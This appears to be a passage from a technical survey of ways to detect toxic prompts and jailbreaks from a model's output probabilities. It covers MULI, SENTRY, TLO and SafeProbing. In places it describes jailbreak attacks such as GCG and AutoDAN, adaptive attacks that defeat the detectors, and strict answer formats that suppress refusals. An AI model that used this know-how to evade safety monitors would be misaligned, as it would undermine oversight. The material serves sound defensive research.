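In the toy model from the first section, the log-odds of "Sorry" were −2.35 on the harmless request and −1.14 on the harmful one. The log-odds of "Here" were −1.17 and −2.33. Suppose *m* is −2, *s* is 0.5 and *b* is −1, and only two tokens have weights, 1 for "Sorry" and −0.5 for "Here". The harmless request then scores −0.70 − 0.83 − 1 = −2.53, and the harmful one scores 1.72 + 0.33 − 1 = 1.05. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), converts these scores to probabilities of 0.07 and 0.74.

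Training picks the weights that minimise

Σ cross-entropy(sigmoid(score), label) + λ × Σ |w|,

where the label is 1 for a toxic prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second, known as the lasso penalty, charges for every unit of weight, so most tokens end up with a weight close to zero. This is why the method is called sparse logistic regression.

Hu and colleagues trained MULI on 5,082 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages that real users sent to a chatbot, and tested it on 5,083 others, of which 362 were toxic. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. Random scoring would give an AUPRC of about 7, because 7% of the test prompts are toxic.

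| Detector | AUPRC | Toxic prompts caught at 1% false positives | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 91.29 | 81.22% | 42.54% |
| Logit of "Cannot" alone | 54.01 | 33.98% | 8.29% |
| Original Llama Guard | 70.14 | 49.72% | 5.25% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 63.14 | 38.95% | 6.08% |

At the strictest of these settings, MULI caught 154 of the 362 toxic prompts and Llama Guard caught 19. Part of the gap arises because MULI had trained on prompts from the same collection, labelled under the same rules, whereas Llama Guard applied Meta's policy. The gap was smaller on OpenAI's moderation test, which MULI had not trained on. At a 0.1% false positive rate, MULI caught 24.90%, Llama Guard 14.56% and OpenAI's service 15.13%. On a third set, LMSYS-Chat-1M, MULI trained on ToxicChat caught 31.31%, compared with 7.29% for Llama Guard, but this was half of what OpenAI's service caught.

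Converting the probabilities to log-odds was essential. When Hu and colleagues trained the detector on plain probabilities instead, its AUPRC fell to 36.50 and its best accuracy was 92.88%, the same as calling every prompt harmless. This is probably because changes in very small probabilities have little effect on the detector until they are converted to log-odds.

The detector reached an AUPRC of 76.92 when trained on only nine harmless prompts and one toxic one. It needed so little data because the scores of toxic and harmless prompts are already far apart.

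### What the weights explain

Because the score is a sum, an engineer can list how much each token contributed to any flag. As an account of the regression, that list is complete and faithful. Hu and colleagues wanted the weights to show more, namely that the detector partly relies on the model's tendency to refuse. They picked five tokens that often open a refusal and five that often open a helpful answer, and ranked the weight of each among all the weights:

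rank(w) = number of weights larger than w / number of all weights.

The table shows seven of the ten tokens. The last column is for a detector trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

| Token | 10 examples | 1,000 examples | All of ToxicChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.28% | 16.17% | 6.43% | 1.40% |
| Sorry | 6.75% | 52.65% | 80.43% | 2.41% |
| Cannot | 23.54% | 4.87% | 0.56% | 9.78% |
| Unable | 38.72% | 6.41% | 0.10% | 3.70% |
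| OK | 85.81% | 83.35% | 93.84% | 58.42% |
| Sure | 93.41% | 70.05% | 25.98% | 90.71% |
| Yes | 86.36% | 78.16% | 20.50% | 59.46% |

According to the paper's text, a rank near 0 links a token to harmless prompts and a rank near 1 links it to toxic ones. But the formula implies the opposite. It gives the largest weight a rank of 0, and a large positive weight pushes the score towards 1, the label for toxic prompts. The formula also fits the idea behind the method, since it makes "Unable" and "Cannot" strong signs of a toxic prompt. The text's description is presumably a mistake, but readers who follow it would interpret every weight the wrong way round.

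Read in the correct direction, the ranks partly support the refusal account, but they also change a great deal. "Sorry" falls from the top 7% of weights to a rank of 80.43%. Hu and colleagues note that weights ranked between 15% and 85% are usually very close to zero, so the full detector hardly uses "Sorry", while "Unable" and "Cannot" rise into the top 1%. When the training prompts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, "Sorry" is back near the top. Llama 2 is the same model in every column, so we can't infer anything about how it refuses from these changes.

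The lasso penalty probably causes much of this movement. Suppose "Sorry" and "Unable" always had the same rescaled log-odds, and the best score needed a total weight of 2 on that shared value. The regression could put 2 on "Sorry", 2 on "Unable" or 1 on each. All three options would give any prompt the same score and have the same penalty, because the weights add up to 2 each time. But suppose "Unable" responds 5% more strongly to the toxic prompts in one training set. A weight of about 1.9 on "Unable" then has the same effect as 2 on "Sorry", so the regression minimizes the penalty by keeping "Unable" and dropping "Sorry". A slightly different set of prompts could reverse the choice.

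A penalty on squared weights favours sharing weight, because 1² + 1² is half of 2². Hu and colleagues tried this penalty and no penalty, and got AUPRCs of 90.66 and 89.05 respectively, close to the lasso's 91.29. At a 0.1% false positive rate, both versions caught slightly more toxic prompts than the lasso. Detection performance therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of weights over another as an explanation.

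The length of training may also matter. If the smaller runs used the same settings as the full one, the ten-example detector took 500 training steps and the full detector about 20,000. Early in training, a token's weight mostly reflects how well that token predicts toxicity by itself. Later steps shift weight between tokens that carry overlapping information. This would explain why the detector with the least data has the most intuitive ranks for "Sorry", "Sure" and "Yes".

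A near-zero weight for "Sorry" therefore means that the token adds little once the others are in the sum. The token is still informative, since its logit alone sorted 81% of the small test correctly. About 30 tokens rank above "Unable", at 0.10%, and nearly 200 rank above "Cannot", at 0.56%. Hu and colleagues chose their ten tokens in advance and do not list the ones with the largest weights, which might be refusal words, fragments of words or punctuation. An operator who wants to show reviewers a list of influential tokens should at least refit the detector on several random samples of the training data and keep only the tokens that appear every time.

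### Tendency to refuse, or topic

Hu and colleagues think MULI works because safety training raises the probability of a refusal on toxic prompts, and this increase is still detectable when the training to be helpful leads the model to comply. The best support for this explanation is their comparison of MULI detectors built on many models with each model's resistance to handwritten jailbreaks, as measured by HarmBench. More resistant models tended to have better detectors. Detectors built on the Llama 2 models had the highest AUPRC, about 91.5.

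GPT-2 is hard to fit into this account. It is a 2019 base model with no refusal training, yet its detector reached an AUPRC of 63.47. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it caught 9.39% of toxic prompts, more than the original Llama Guard or OpenAI's service. GPT-2's next-token probabilities depend on a prompt's subject and style, so a regression can learn to tell an obscene message from a question about spreadsheets even if the model has no tendency to refuse.

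Results from Flan-T5, a family of models that Google trained to follow instructions for academic language tasks, support the same conclusion. Its detectors scored 49.67 with the small model, 73.04 with the large and 77.99 with the XL. The models share one training recipe, so better general language ability probably explains the gain. It could also partly explain the link between resistance and detection across models, because the most resistant models were also among the more capable ones.

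Storing Llama 2 7B's weights with less precision lowered the AUPRC from 91.43 to 78.37, which complicates both accounts. A compressed chat model should still refuse most toxic requests and recognise most topics, so part of MULI's performance seems to depend on small differences in the scores of unlikely tokens.

The detector's mistakes are ambiguous too. The harmless ToxicChat prompts with the highest scores asked for flirtatious lines, a suggestive tweet and "something risque". Llama 2 might well refuse these, but they are also close in topic to the prompts the labellers called toxic. One miss fits the refusal account better. A toxic prompt with one of the lowest scores hid an obscene sentence inside a request to compare the names in two texts, and told the model to answer only yes or no. Epifantsev and colleagues found that a strict answer format suppresses refusal tokens, which may have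 happened here.

MULI probably uses both the model's tendency to refuse and the topic of the prompt. Comparing detectors built on the same model before and after chat training would help estimate how much each contributes, because the two versions have the same size and much the same knowledge of topics. Hu and colleagues did not run that comparison. Even a detector that measured only the tendency to refuse would not be measuring harm, since chat models also write "I cannot" when a request lacks the information they need.

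### Detectors that ignore the words

If the weights of individual words are unstable, a detector can ignore the words and use only the spread of the probability. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 detect jailbreaks this way.

| Detector | What it reads | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Free Jailbreak Detection | The probability of the most likely first token | Flags low values |
| Single-Pass Detection | The 50 largest probabilities at each of the first five positions | A trained classifier |
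| SENTRY | The probabilities of the first ten tokens the model writes | Flags high average surprise |

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, call the highest first-token probability the model's confidence, and observe that Llama 2 is less confident after a jailbreak than after a harmless prompt. They widen this gap by putting a short sentence, such as "You are a good Assistant.", before every request and by temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant. Temperature can change which of two prompts gets the higher score when there are more than two possible tokens, but not when there are only two possible answers, as in a guard's verdict. In their example, one prompt has logits 10, 9 and 1 and another has 10, 8 and 8, giving confidences of 0.73 and 0.79. Dividing the logits by 2 reverses the order, with confidences of 0.62 and 0.58.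 The second prompt's confidence falls more because the probabilities of both its other tokens rise substantially.

Most of the improvement comes from the added sentence. On Llama 2 7B, with jailbreaks from AutoDAN, a program that evolves readable attack texts, the AUC was 0.874 for plain confidence, 0.887 with temperature scaling, 0.944 with the sentence and 0.958 with both. The detector increased the time for a run from 394 seconds to 396.

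Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, keep much more of the distribution. For each of the first five tokens of the reply, they sort the probabilities, take the 50 largest and record the negative logarithm of each. The resulting 250 numbers show how steeply the probabilities fall off, but not which tokens they belong to. A support vector machine then classifies the prompt. This standard method looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups of training examples, and the version used here allows the boundary to curve.

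On Llama 2, the detector caught every AutoDAN jailbreak and 99.75% of those from GCG, a program that appends a string of near-gibberish to a request. It raised false alarms on 0.25% of one harmless test set and none of another. On Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model with weaker safety training, it caught 95.75% of AutoDAN jailbreaks and 99% of GCG jailbreaks, but flagged about 12% of harmless prompts. Candogan and colleagues also adapted the method to OpenAI's models, whose interface revealed only the five largest probabilities. They read 25 positions instead of five and caught 87.2% of jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and 85% on GPT-4, with false alarms on about 10% of harmless prompts. The GPT-4 test had only 40 jailbreaks.

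SENTRY measures how unlikely the model's own words were. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, let the model write ten tokens, always choosing the most likely one, and compute

score = Σ r × (−ln p),

where *p* is the probability of each written token and *r* is its importance. To find the importance, they delete the token and measure how much the meaning of the sentence changes, then rescale so that the ten values add up to 1. Suppose a reply had three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and importances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The score would be 0.02 + 0.21 + 0.80 = 1.03. Without the importances, the average would be 0.80. The weighting keeps a surprising comma from counting as much as a surprising noun.

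On jailbreaks aimed at Llama-3-8B, SENTRY reached an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.69 when the tokens were weighted equally and 0.63 for Llama Guard 3 1B. Llama Guard was at a disadvantage because it was classifying ten-token fragments of replies. On Vicuna, Llama Guard scored 0.88 and SENTRY 0.45.

A related detector, described in *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), uses only the prompt. It measures entropy, or how evenly the probability is spread, at each token and summarises the values with statistics such as the average, maximum and slope.

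### New attacks and ordinary traffic

A detector can learn features specific to the attacks it was trained on. When Candogan and colleagues trained theirs on GCG alone, it caught 98% of GCG jailbreaks against Vicuna and none from AutoDAN. Trained on AutoDAN alone, it caught 98.5% of AutoDAN jailbreaks and none from GCG. Training on one attack helped somewhat with similar ones. Training on PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, was enough to catch 84% of jailbreaks that rely on persuasion. Candogan and colleagues conclude that the training data needs one example of each family of attack. They add that retraining takes only seconds, though this helps only after someone has noticed the new family.

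The detector can also wrongly flag harmless prompts of a kind not found in its training data. On Vicuna, it flagged 67.6% of a set of programming tasks. Adding 200 such tasks to the training data cut this to 8.6%. On Llama 2, the rate was 0.2% even without the added tasks.

SENTRY needs no examples of attacks, which Rubenbauer and colleagues count as one of its main advantages. It sets its threshold at the 75th percentile of harmless prompts' scores, so it flags a quarter of the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. In the earlier example of a million prompts, that rate would produce about 250,000 false alarms.

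The real false-alarm rate could be higher still. Rubenbauer and colleagues used 50 harmless prompts to set the threshold for Llama-3-8B at 0.21. They later scored 2,000 prompts from another dataset to check whether 50 were enough, and judged that the results generalise fairly well. But the middle half of the new harmless scores ran from 0.13 to 0.34 and averaged 0.24, so a threshold of 0.21 would probably flag more than half of the new harmless prompts.

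Attackers who know the method can also target it. Chen and colleagues adapted GCG to defeat their own detector on Vicuna 7B, and its AUC dropped to 0.476, slightly worse than guessing. When the attacks were prepared on a different model, AUCs were near 0.9. Candogan and colleagues searched for jailbreaks of Llama 2 that keep the first-token distribution close to that of harmless prompts. They found none in 500 steps for any of the requests they tried, while ordinary GCG usually succeeded within 300. Llama 2 is much harder to jailbreak than Vicuna, so the different results may be due more to the models than to the detectors.

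### What an uncertain opening means

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations for the low confidence they observed. The jailbreak text may draw the model's attention away from everything else. The model may still put some probability on a refusal, which leaves less for the compliant opening. Or the prompt may be unlike anything in the training data. None of the three explains all the results, but Chen and colleagues favour the first and support it by analysing which parts of the input most influence the first token.

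Not all jailbreaks produce low confidence. The table shows the AUC against AutoDAN, with temperature scaling applied in both columns.

| Model | Confidence | Confidence with added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.887 | 0.958 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.890 | 0.921 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.708 | 0.895 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.771 | 0.747 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.171 | 0.796 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.047 | 0.937 |

An AUC of 0.047 means that Vicuna 13B was nearly always more confident after a jailbreak than after a harmless prompt, so flagging high confidence would have worked very well on that model. AutoDAN searches for prompts that make the reply begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is", so a successful search should raise the probability of "Sure". On a model that refuses firmly, the search may stop when "Sure" is only slightly more likely than "Sorry", leaving the probability split between them. On a model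 that complies easily, the search may push "Sure" close to certainty. This would also explain why plain confidence, Single-Pass Detection and SENTRY all do better on Llama models than on Vicuna, though nobody has tested it directly. However, with the added sentence, Free Jailbreak Detection does slightly better on Vicuna 13B than on Llama 2 13B.

The sentence that reverses the result on Vicuna has little to do with safety. On Llama 2 7B, "Let's think step by step" raised the AUC against AutoDAN to 0.961, almost as much as a request to answer in a way that promotes safety (0.962). Wording also affected the detector built by Candogan and colleagues. When they told Vicuna to begin its answers to harmless questions with "Sure, here is", the share of false alarms fell from 11.8% to 0.5%.

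SENTRY's scores show that uncertainty is not a measure of harm. On Llama 2, plainly harmful requests scored 0.01, harmless ones 0.14 and jailbreaks 0.42. The model refuses plainly harmful requests with a stock phrase it is nearly certain of, so these requests look the safest. This does no damage when the model has already refused, but an operator should read a high score as a sign that the model was uncertain how to begin its reply, and use something else to judge harm.

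Much of the hesitation may come from the strange format of the attacks. Rubenbauer and colleagues wrapped each of 50 harmful requests in the same long text, which for most models included random colour names and instructions to talk in code. On a version of Llama 8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, jailbreaks scored 0.81 on average, and the 25th and 75th percentiles were also 0.81. The requests differed, so the wrapper must have determined the score almost entirely. The harmless prompts in all three studies are ordinary prompts without a wrapper, so a detector of odd formatting would also do well on these tests.

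In the toy model, removing the words from the probabilities hides much of the difference between the two requests. Sorted by size, the probabilities are 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032 for the harmless request and 0.660, 0.243, 0.089 and 0.007 for the harmful one. The three largest barely differ because "Sorry" and "Here" have swapped ranks. A detector that uses only the highest probability would rate the harmful request as slightly safer.

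## Sorting tokens into refusal and compliance words

A person can sort a few dozen words into named groups, such as "refusal" and "compliance", and a detector can then compare the groups instead of learning a weight for each word. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) do this at every step of a reply. Their method, Temporal Logit Observability (TLO), needs no training.

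Developers usually grade a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfills. A rate of 55% doesn't show whether the model initially tended towards refusal before complying, or showed no such tendency. TLO is an attempt to distinguish these cases.

### From two word lists to one number

The refusal list has 26 entries, including "I can't", "Sorry", "policy" and "illegal". The compliance list has 21, including "Sure", "Step 1", "Next" and "Tutorial". TLO breaks each entry into tokens and ignores their order, so "Step" and "1" each count as compliance tokens wherever they appear. On Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 51 refusal tokens and 52 compliance tokens. The two sets together contain at most 102 different tokens, so at least one token is in both sets, probably "can", from "I can't" and "You can".

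At each step, TLO takes the ten highest logits from each list and computes

refusal margin = mean logit of the ten compliance tokens − mean logit of the ten refusal tokens.

A positive margin means the compliance tokens have the higher average. A margin of 2 means a typical compliance token among the ten is about 7.4 times as probable as a typical refusal token.

The margin compares the average logits of the two lists, but the model writes one token at a time, and that token's logit may be far from its list's average. Suppose each list had only two tokens, with logits of 12 for "Sorry" and 2 for "policy" in the refusal list, and 9 for "Sure" and 8 for "First" in the compliance list. The refusal average is 7 and the compliance average is 8.5, so the margin is +1.5 in favor of compliance. Yet if the model could choose only among these four tokens, "Sorry" would have a probability of 0.94. Averaging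 keeps one erratic token from dominating the margin, but it can also make the margin positive when the model is about to write a refusal word. This may be why the average starting margin on harmful requests was positive for every model and attack that Park and colleagues tested, even where the model went on to resist 95% of the attacks.

### One reply, step by step

The invented reply below opens politely and then refuses. Each row gives the averages just before the model writes the token.

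| Step | Token written | Compliance average | Refusal average | Refusal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Of | 9.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | course | 8.0 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | . | 6.5 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | However | 7.0 | 7.6 | −0.6 |
| 5 | , | 4.0 | 5.8 | −1.8 |
| 6 | I | 8.2 | 9.6 | −1.4 |
| 7 | cannot | 7.9 | 8.7 | −0.8 |
| 8 | help | 5.4 | 6.0 | −0.6 |

The crossing step is the first step with a negative margin, which is step 4 here. The margin averages 0.24 over the first five steps and −0.2 over the whole reply. A reply has a sign reversal when its early average is positive but its overall average is negative.

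Park and colleagues show two replies from Mistral-7B to the same harmful question under different attacks. Both replies began with positive margins, 4.59 and 3.31. The margin turned negative at step 5 in the attack that failed, but not until step 42 in the attack that succeeded, where the average stayed positive.

This contrast holds only loosely across all the tests. The sign reversed in 40.0% of failed attacks and 7.7% of successful ones. But 49.7% of failed attacks had a positive average margin, so a positive average is weak evidence that the model complied.

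The margin may swing within a refusal because refusal words come at particular positions. In ten refusals from *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a paper on keeping models safe when they sample less likely tokens, "sorry" was the third token and "cannot", "can" or "don" was the seventh. Between them, a model writes something like ", but I", which has little to do with either list. No entry on TLO's refusal list covers the "don" of "I don't".

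### Comparing models and attacks

Raw margins differ too much between models to compare directly. On harmful requests, the average starting margin was between 7 and 12 on Qwen2.5-7B but between 0.6 and 4.4 on Llama-3.1-8B. Park and colleagues therefore place the successful attacks on a scale between two reference groups:

relative position = (M_success − M_harmful) / (M_benign − M_harmful).

Each M is an average margin for one model and one attack. M_success is averaged over successful attacks, M_harmful over all harmful requests, and M_benign over harmless requests in the same attack format. A position of 0 means successful attacks resemble the average harmful request, and 1 means they resemble harmless requests.

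For Llama-3.1-8B under DeepInception, one of the three attacks tested, the margin over whole replies averaged −0.11 for harmful requests, 0.72 for harmless ones and about 0.59 for successful attacks. The relative position is (0.59 + 0.11) / (0.72 + 0.11), or 0.84. The same calculation with the starting margin gives 0.35. The successful attacks began closer to the harmful average, but their margin over the whole reply was much closer to the harmless average.

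This case is at (0.35, 0.84) on a plot with the value for the start of the reply on one axis and the value for the whole reply on the other. Mistral-7B under the GCG attack is at (0.30, −0.17), although the success rates are nearly the same (56.7% for Mistral-7B and 55.0% for this case). Park and colleagues present the distance of 1.01 between the two points as evidence that similar success rates can hide different kinds of failure.

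Part of that distance comes from a reversed scale. On Mistral under GCG, the average margin was −0.52 for harmless requests and +0.16 for harmful ones, so the denominator is negative. Successful attacks had a slightly more positive margin than the harmful average, as on Llama, but dividing by the negative denominator made their position negative. If the position were +0.17, the distance would be about 0.67. The reversal also makes the lists' names questionable, since refusal words did better in replies to harmless requests than in replies to harmful ones.

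The formula also moves every position towards zero as attacks succeed more often. Because the successful attacks are part of the harmful average,

M_success − M_harmful = (1 − success rate) × (M_success − M_failed).

At a success rate of 80%, only a fifth of the difference between successful and failed attacks remains. A position near zero can therefore mean either that the two kinds of attack looked alike or that most attacks succeeded. In the tests, 7 of the 12 combinations of model and attack had positions reliably different from zero. The calculation requires knowing which attacks succeeded, so it can only describe a batch of finished tests, not score a new message.

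### Predicting and stopping a successful attack

Park and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each model 60 harmful requests under each of three attacks: DeepInception, GCG and a multi-turn attack. Llama Guard 3 judged 285 of the 720 replies harmful, an overall attack success rate of 39.6%. The table shows how well each signal separated successful attacks from failed ones.

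| Signal | AUC over all 720 replies | Average AUC within the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing step | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Average margin, first five steps | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Average margin, whole reply | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| Refusal keywords | 0.748 | 0.702 |
| Starting margin | 0.680 | 0.705 |

Over all the replies, the crossing step narrowly beats a search for refusal keywords, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. Within individual combinations of model and attack, it does worse on average. A signal can also raise its overall score by distinguishing attacks that usually work from attacks that usually fail, which is little help in judging an individual reply. The crossing step's AUC also varies widely between combinations. Under GCG, it was 0.987 on Llama, where only five attacks succeeded, and 0.519 on Qwen, where 46 did.

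The starting margin and the margin at step 1 should be the same number, because the model picks its first token from the logits at the end of the prompt. Their AUCs differ by 0.001 on each model. The two axes of the map therefore share one measurement, though it only slightly affects the average over a long reply.

The labels are also uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed 240 replies, chosen to include many on which automatic judges disagreed. They called 108 ambiguous, and Llama Guard agreed with them on 102 of the 132 clear cases.

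Park and colleagues also used the crossing step to decide when to stop a reply. If the margin has not become negative within five steps, their rule stops the reply and substitutes a standard refusal. A model should start to favour refusal early when a request is harmful, so a margin that has not turned negative by then is a warning sign. The rule reduced the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, but its effect depended heavily on the attack.

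| Attack | Success rate without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 57.9% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Multi-turn | 17.1% | 17.1% |

The rule stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks. In each, the refusal tokens must have led the compliance tokens at some point in the first five steps, but the model still complied.

The rule caused no false alarms on plain harmless queries, which is surprising because a model has no reason to refuse them, so the margin should stay positive and the rule should stop the reply. If Park and colleagues applied the rule as written, the margin must have turned negative within five steps on every plain query, and the model then answered normally. A negative margin in these replies can't mean that the model was becoming more likely to refuse. The margin possibly turned negative because openers such as "Sure" and "Certainly"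 become very unlikely once a reply is under way, while the refusal list contains general tokens such as "I" that remain plausible.

When harmless requests came in the format of an attack, the rule stopped 46.0% of the replies. A stricter version also requires the starting margin to be below 6.3. This cut false alarms on these requests to 12.6%, but it lowered the attack success rate by only 17.1 percentage points, compared with 26.5 for the original rule. On Mistral, the extra condition only reduced false alarms from 45.6% to 44.4%, because harmless requests had average starting margins of about 3 to 5 and most were already below the cutoff. A single cutoff on the raw margin can't suit models whose margins have such different ranges.

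### What the two lists measure

Neither list works well by itself. On 11 of the 12 combinations, the average refusal logit over the reply gave an AUC of 0.622 and the average compliance logit gave 0.518, while the difference between them gave 0.787. The two averages have a correlation of 0.979 because all the logits shift up or down together from step to step.

In the invented reply, the balance moves towards refusal between steps 4 and 5, even though the refusal average falls from 7.6 to 5.8. This happens because the compliance average falls further, from 7.0 to 4.0. Someone who looked only at the refusal average would wrongly conclude that refusal had become less likely. Subtracting one average from the other avoids this error by removing the movement they share.

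Even after the subtraction, the margin could reflect the subject or format of a reply as well as the model's willingness to help. The refusal list includes "illegal", "dangerous", "rules" and "terms", which a model can also use in a helpful answer about contract law. The compliance list includes "First", "Next" and "Procedure", which mostly indicate that a text gives instructions.

The choice of words also determines where zero falls. Park and colleagues tried five versions of the lists on 60 of Llama's replies. All five separated successful from failed attacks about equally well, with AUCs of at least 0.964, although few of these attacks succeeded. But adding compliance words raised the average margin from −1.44 to +0.52, so the same replies went from refusal-dominated to compliance-dominated on average. Such a shift has little effect on AUC, but the crossing step and the stop rule both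 depend on where zero falls.

An alternative is to let data choose the words. Park and colleagues compared how often each word occurred in harmful replies and in all the others:

score(word) = ln(share of words in harmful replies) − ln(share of words in other replies).

If a word made up 0.2% of the text in harmful replies and 0.02% in the others, its score would be ln 10, or 2.3. The 25 highest-scoring words became the compliance list and the 25 lowest became the refusal list.

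The resulting lists consist largely of topic words. The compliance words include "phishing", "rootkit" and "deepfake". The refusal words include "cannot" and "harmful", but also "sleep", "cooking" and "solar". The topic words are on the refusal list because the "other replies" included answers to harmless requests, so the method picked up the topics of those requests. The lists share almost no words with the handwritten ones.

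Counting the learnt words in finished replies gave an AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.674 for the handwritten words. Most of this advantage disappeared when lists learnt from one attack were tested on another, which gave AUCs between 0.53 and 0.73. A list of topic words works well as long as the topics stay the same, but its "refusal" column describes the test set more than the model. The handwritten words are less accurate on familiar data, but their meaning doesn't depend on which requests the data contains.

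Park and colleagues also compared the margin with each model's hidden states. At a middle layer, they subtracted the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gave a direction of the kind other researchers have linked to refusal. They then measured how far each step of a reply lay along this direction. A more positive margin should go with a lower value, so the correlation should be negative. On Llama, it was between −0.70 and −0.79 over the first steps of the reply. On Qwen, it was positive for two of the three attacks, at 0.33 for the multi-turn attack and 0.17 for DeepInception. It was negative for the other ten combinations of model and attack, though sometimes as weak as −0.14.

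The failure on Qwen could mean that the English word lists suit that model badly, or that the direction captures something other than refusal, since it was found by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts. Either way, a negative margin on Qwen is poor evidence of the internal state that people associate with refusal. The margin also has a practical limit, because it requires the logits of all the listed tokens, and the top 20 at each step include very few of them.

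### The probability of a whole refusal

Using phrases instead of separate tokens avoids some of the problems of single tokens, because word order counts. For example, the "can" in "You can" does not contribute to the probability of "I can't". A phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If "I" has a probability of 0.6, "can" follows with 0.3 and "'t" follows with 0.9, then "I can't" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.162.

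Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, add up the probabilities of a fixed set S of refusals:

P(refuse) = Σ P(y | prompt), over the phrases y in S.

The set includes short openings such as "Sorry" and "I cannot" as well as full sentences. A long sentence usually adds little, because multiplying many probabilities gives a tiny number. The sum can also count the same reply twice, because the set contains both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with". If the first has a probability of 0.20 and half of its continuations match the second, the two add 0.30 to the total, although only 20% of replies open this way. The total is therefore not strictly a probability, but it is still a useful index of change.

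Lu and colleagues used it to watch refusal develop during training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals, and tracked three prompts: a question about "terminating people I don't like", a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company, and a request for a description of a hurricane forming. The refusal totals for the first two rose and fell together. Even the total for the hurricane prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. As with "Sorry" in the toy model, the replies might not show the change. Three prompts are too few to show how common this is, and the hurricane prompt's total moved much less in two larger models.

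A single phrase can also stand in for the whole set. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) measures refusal in Llama-3.2-3B as ln p("I can't"). This probability is the sum for the phrase with a straight apostrophe and with a curly one, because each has its own token. The phrase accounts for about 88% of the model's refusals. On a balanced sample, its log-probability separated refused prompts from answered ones with an AUC of 0.764. The measure misses refusals that correct a false premise or steer the user elsewhere without saying "I can't".

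The estimated log-probabilities are hard to interpret. Habibi and colleagues fitted a regression that estimates ln p("I can't") from features of the model's hidden states, and found that the cutoffs that best identified refusals were between about −26 and −28. A log-probability of −28 is a probability of less than one in a trillion. Their explanation is that the phrase has a low probability even on prompts the model refuses. But if a model opens most of its refusals with "I can't", the phrase should be fairly likely on those prompts. The cutoffs may therefore reflect the regression, or the way the program scored the phrase, more than the model's chance of refusing. The ranking of the prompts, and so the AUC, could still be sound.

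### A warning inserted into the reply

All of these readings concern words that the model might write next. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, instead test how well a warning would fit. They had noticed that jailbroken models sometimes give harmful instructions and then add a disclaimer. Their method, SafeProbing, pauses partway through a reply, adds "Note that this is" to a copy of the text, and measures how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical":

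warning loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token), over the n tokens of "illegal and unethical".

If three tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss would be (0.69 + 0.11 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.34. A low loss means the model assigns the warning a high probability. SafeProbing checks a random 20% of the steps, and if the loss falls below 2.0 at any of them, it replaces the reply with a refusal. That cutoff corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.14. The user never sees the inserted sentence.

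Zhao and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to separate the two cases more clearly, using about 1,000 examples. They convert the loss L on the full warning sentence into a score,

f(L) = 2 / (1 + exp(β × L)),

and push the score towards 1 for harmful replies and 0 for harmless ones. With β = 0.5, the value they chose for Qwen, a loss of 0 gives a score of 1, a loss of 2 gives 0.54 and a loss of 8 gives 0.04. The original model still writes the reply, and the trained copy only checks it.

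Across seven jailbreaks, SafeProbing raised the share of requests that ended in a safe reply from 31.0% to 95.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3% to 98.2% on Mistral-7B. The simpler method of asking the model to judge its own finished reply was nearly as good on Mistral, at 93.6%, but reached only 80.1% on Qwen. SafeProbing keeps most of its benefit without the extra training. On three of the jailbreaks, the untrained version kept 90.3% of replies safe on Qwen, compared with 93.1% after training. The untrained version wrongly refused 23 of 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording, compared with 18 after training.

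The timing of the check mattered much more on Qwen. The table shows the share of requests that ended in a safe reply there.

| Jailbreak | No defence | One check at the end | Checks at 5% of steps | Checks at 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.7% | 28.8% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 20.4% | 33.1% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| DRA | 5.6% | 61.5% | 93.3% | 95.6% |

Checking 5% of the steps made replies take about 12% longer, and checking 20% made them take 48% longer.

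Losses measured at different points in a reply suggest why a check at the end fails. In a guide to identity theft, the loss was 4.37 after the introduction, 0.16 after a passage on collecting victims' details, and 5.29 after a closing sentence about how organisations can protect themselves. "This" in "Note that this is" seems to refer mainly to the latest passage, so the warning no longer fits when a model ends a harmful reply with a responsible statement, even though the harmful content remains.

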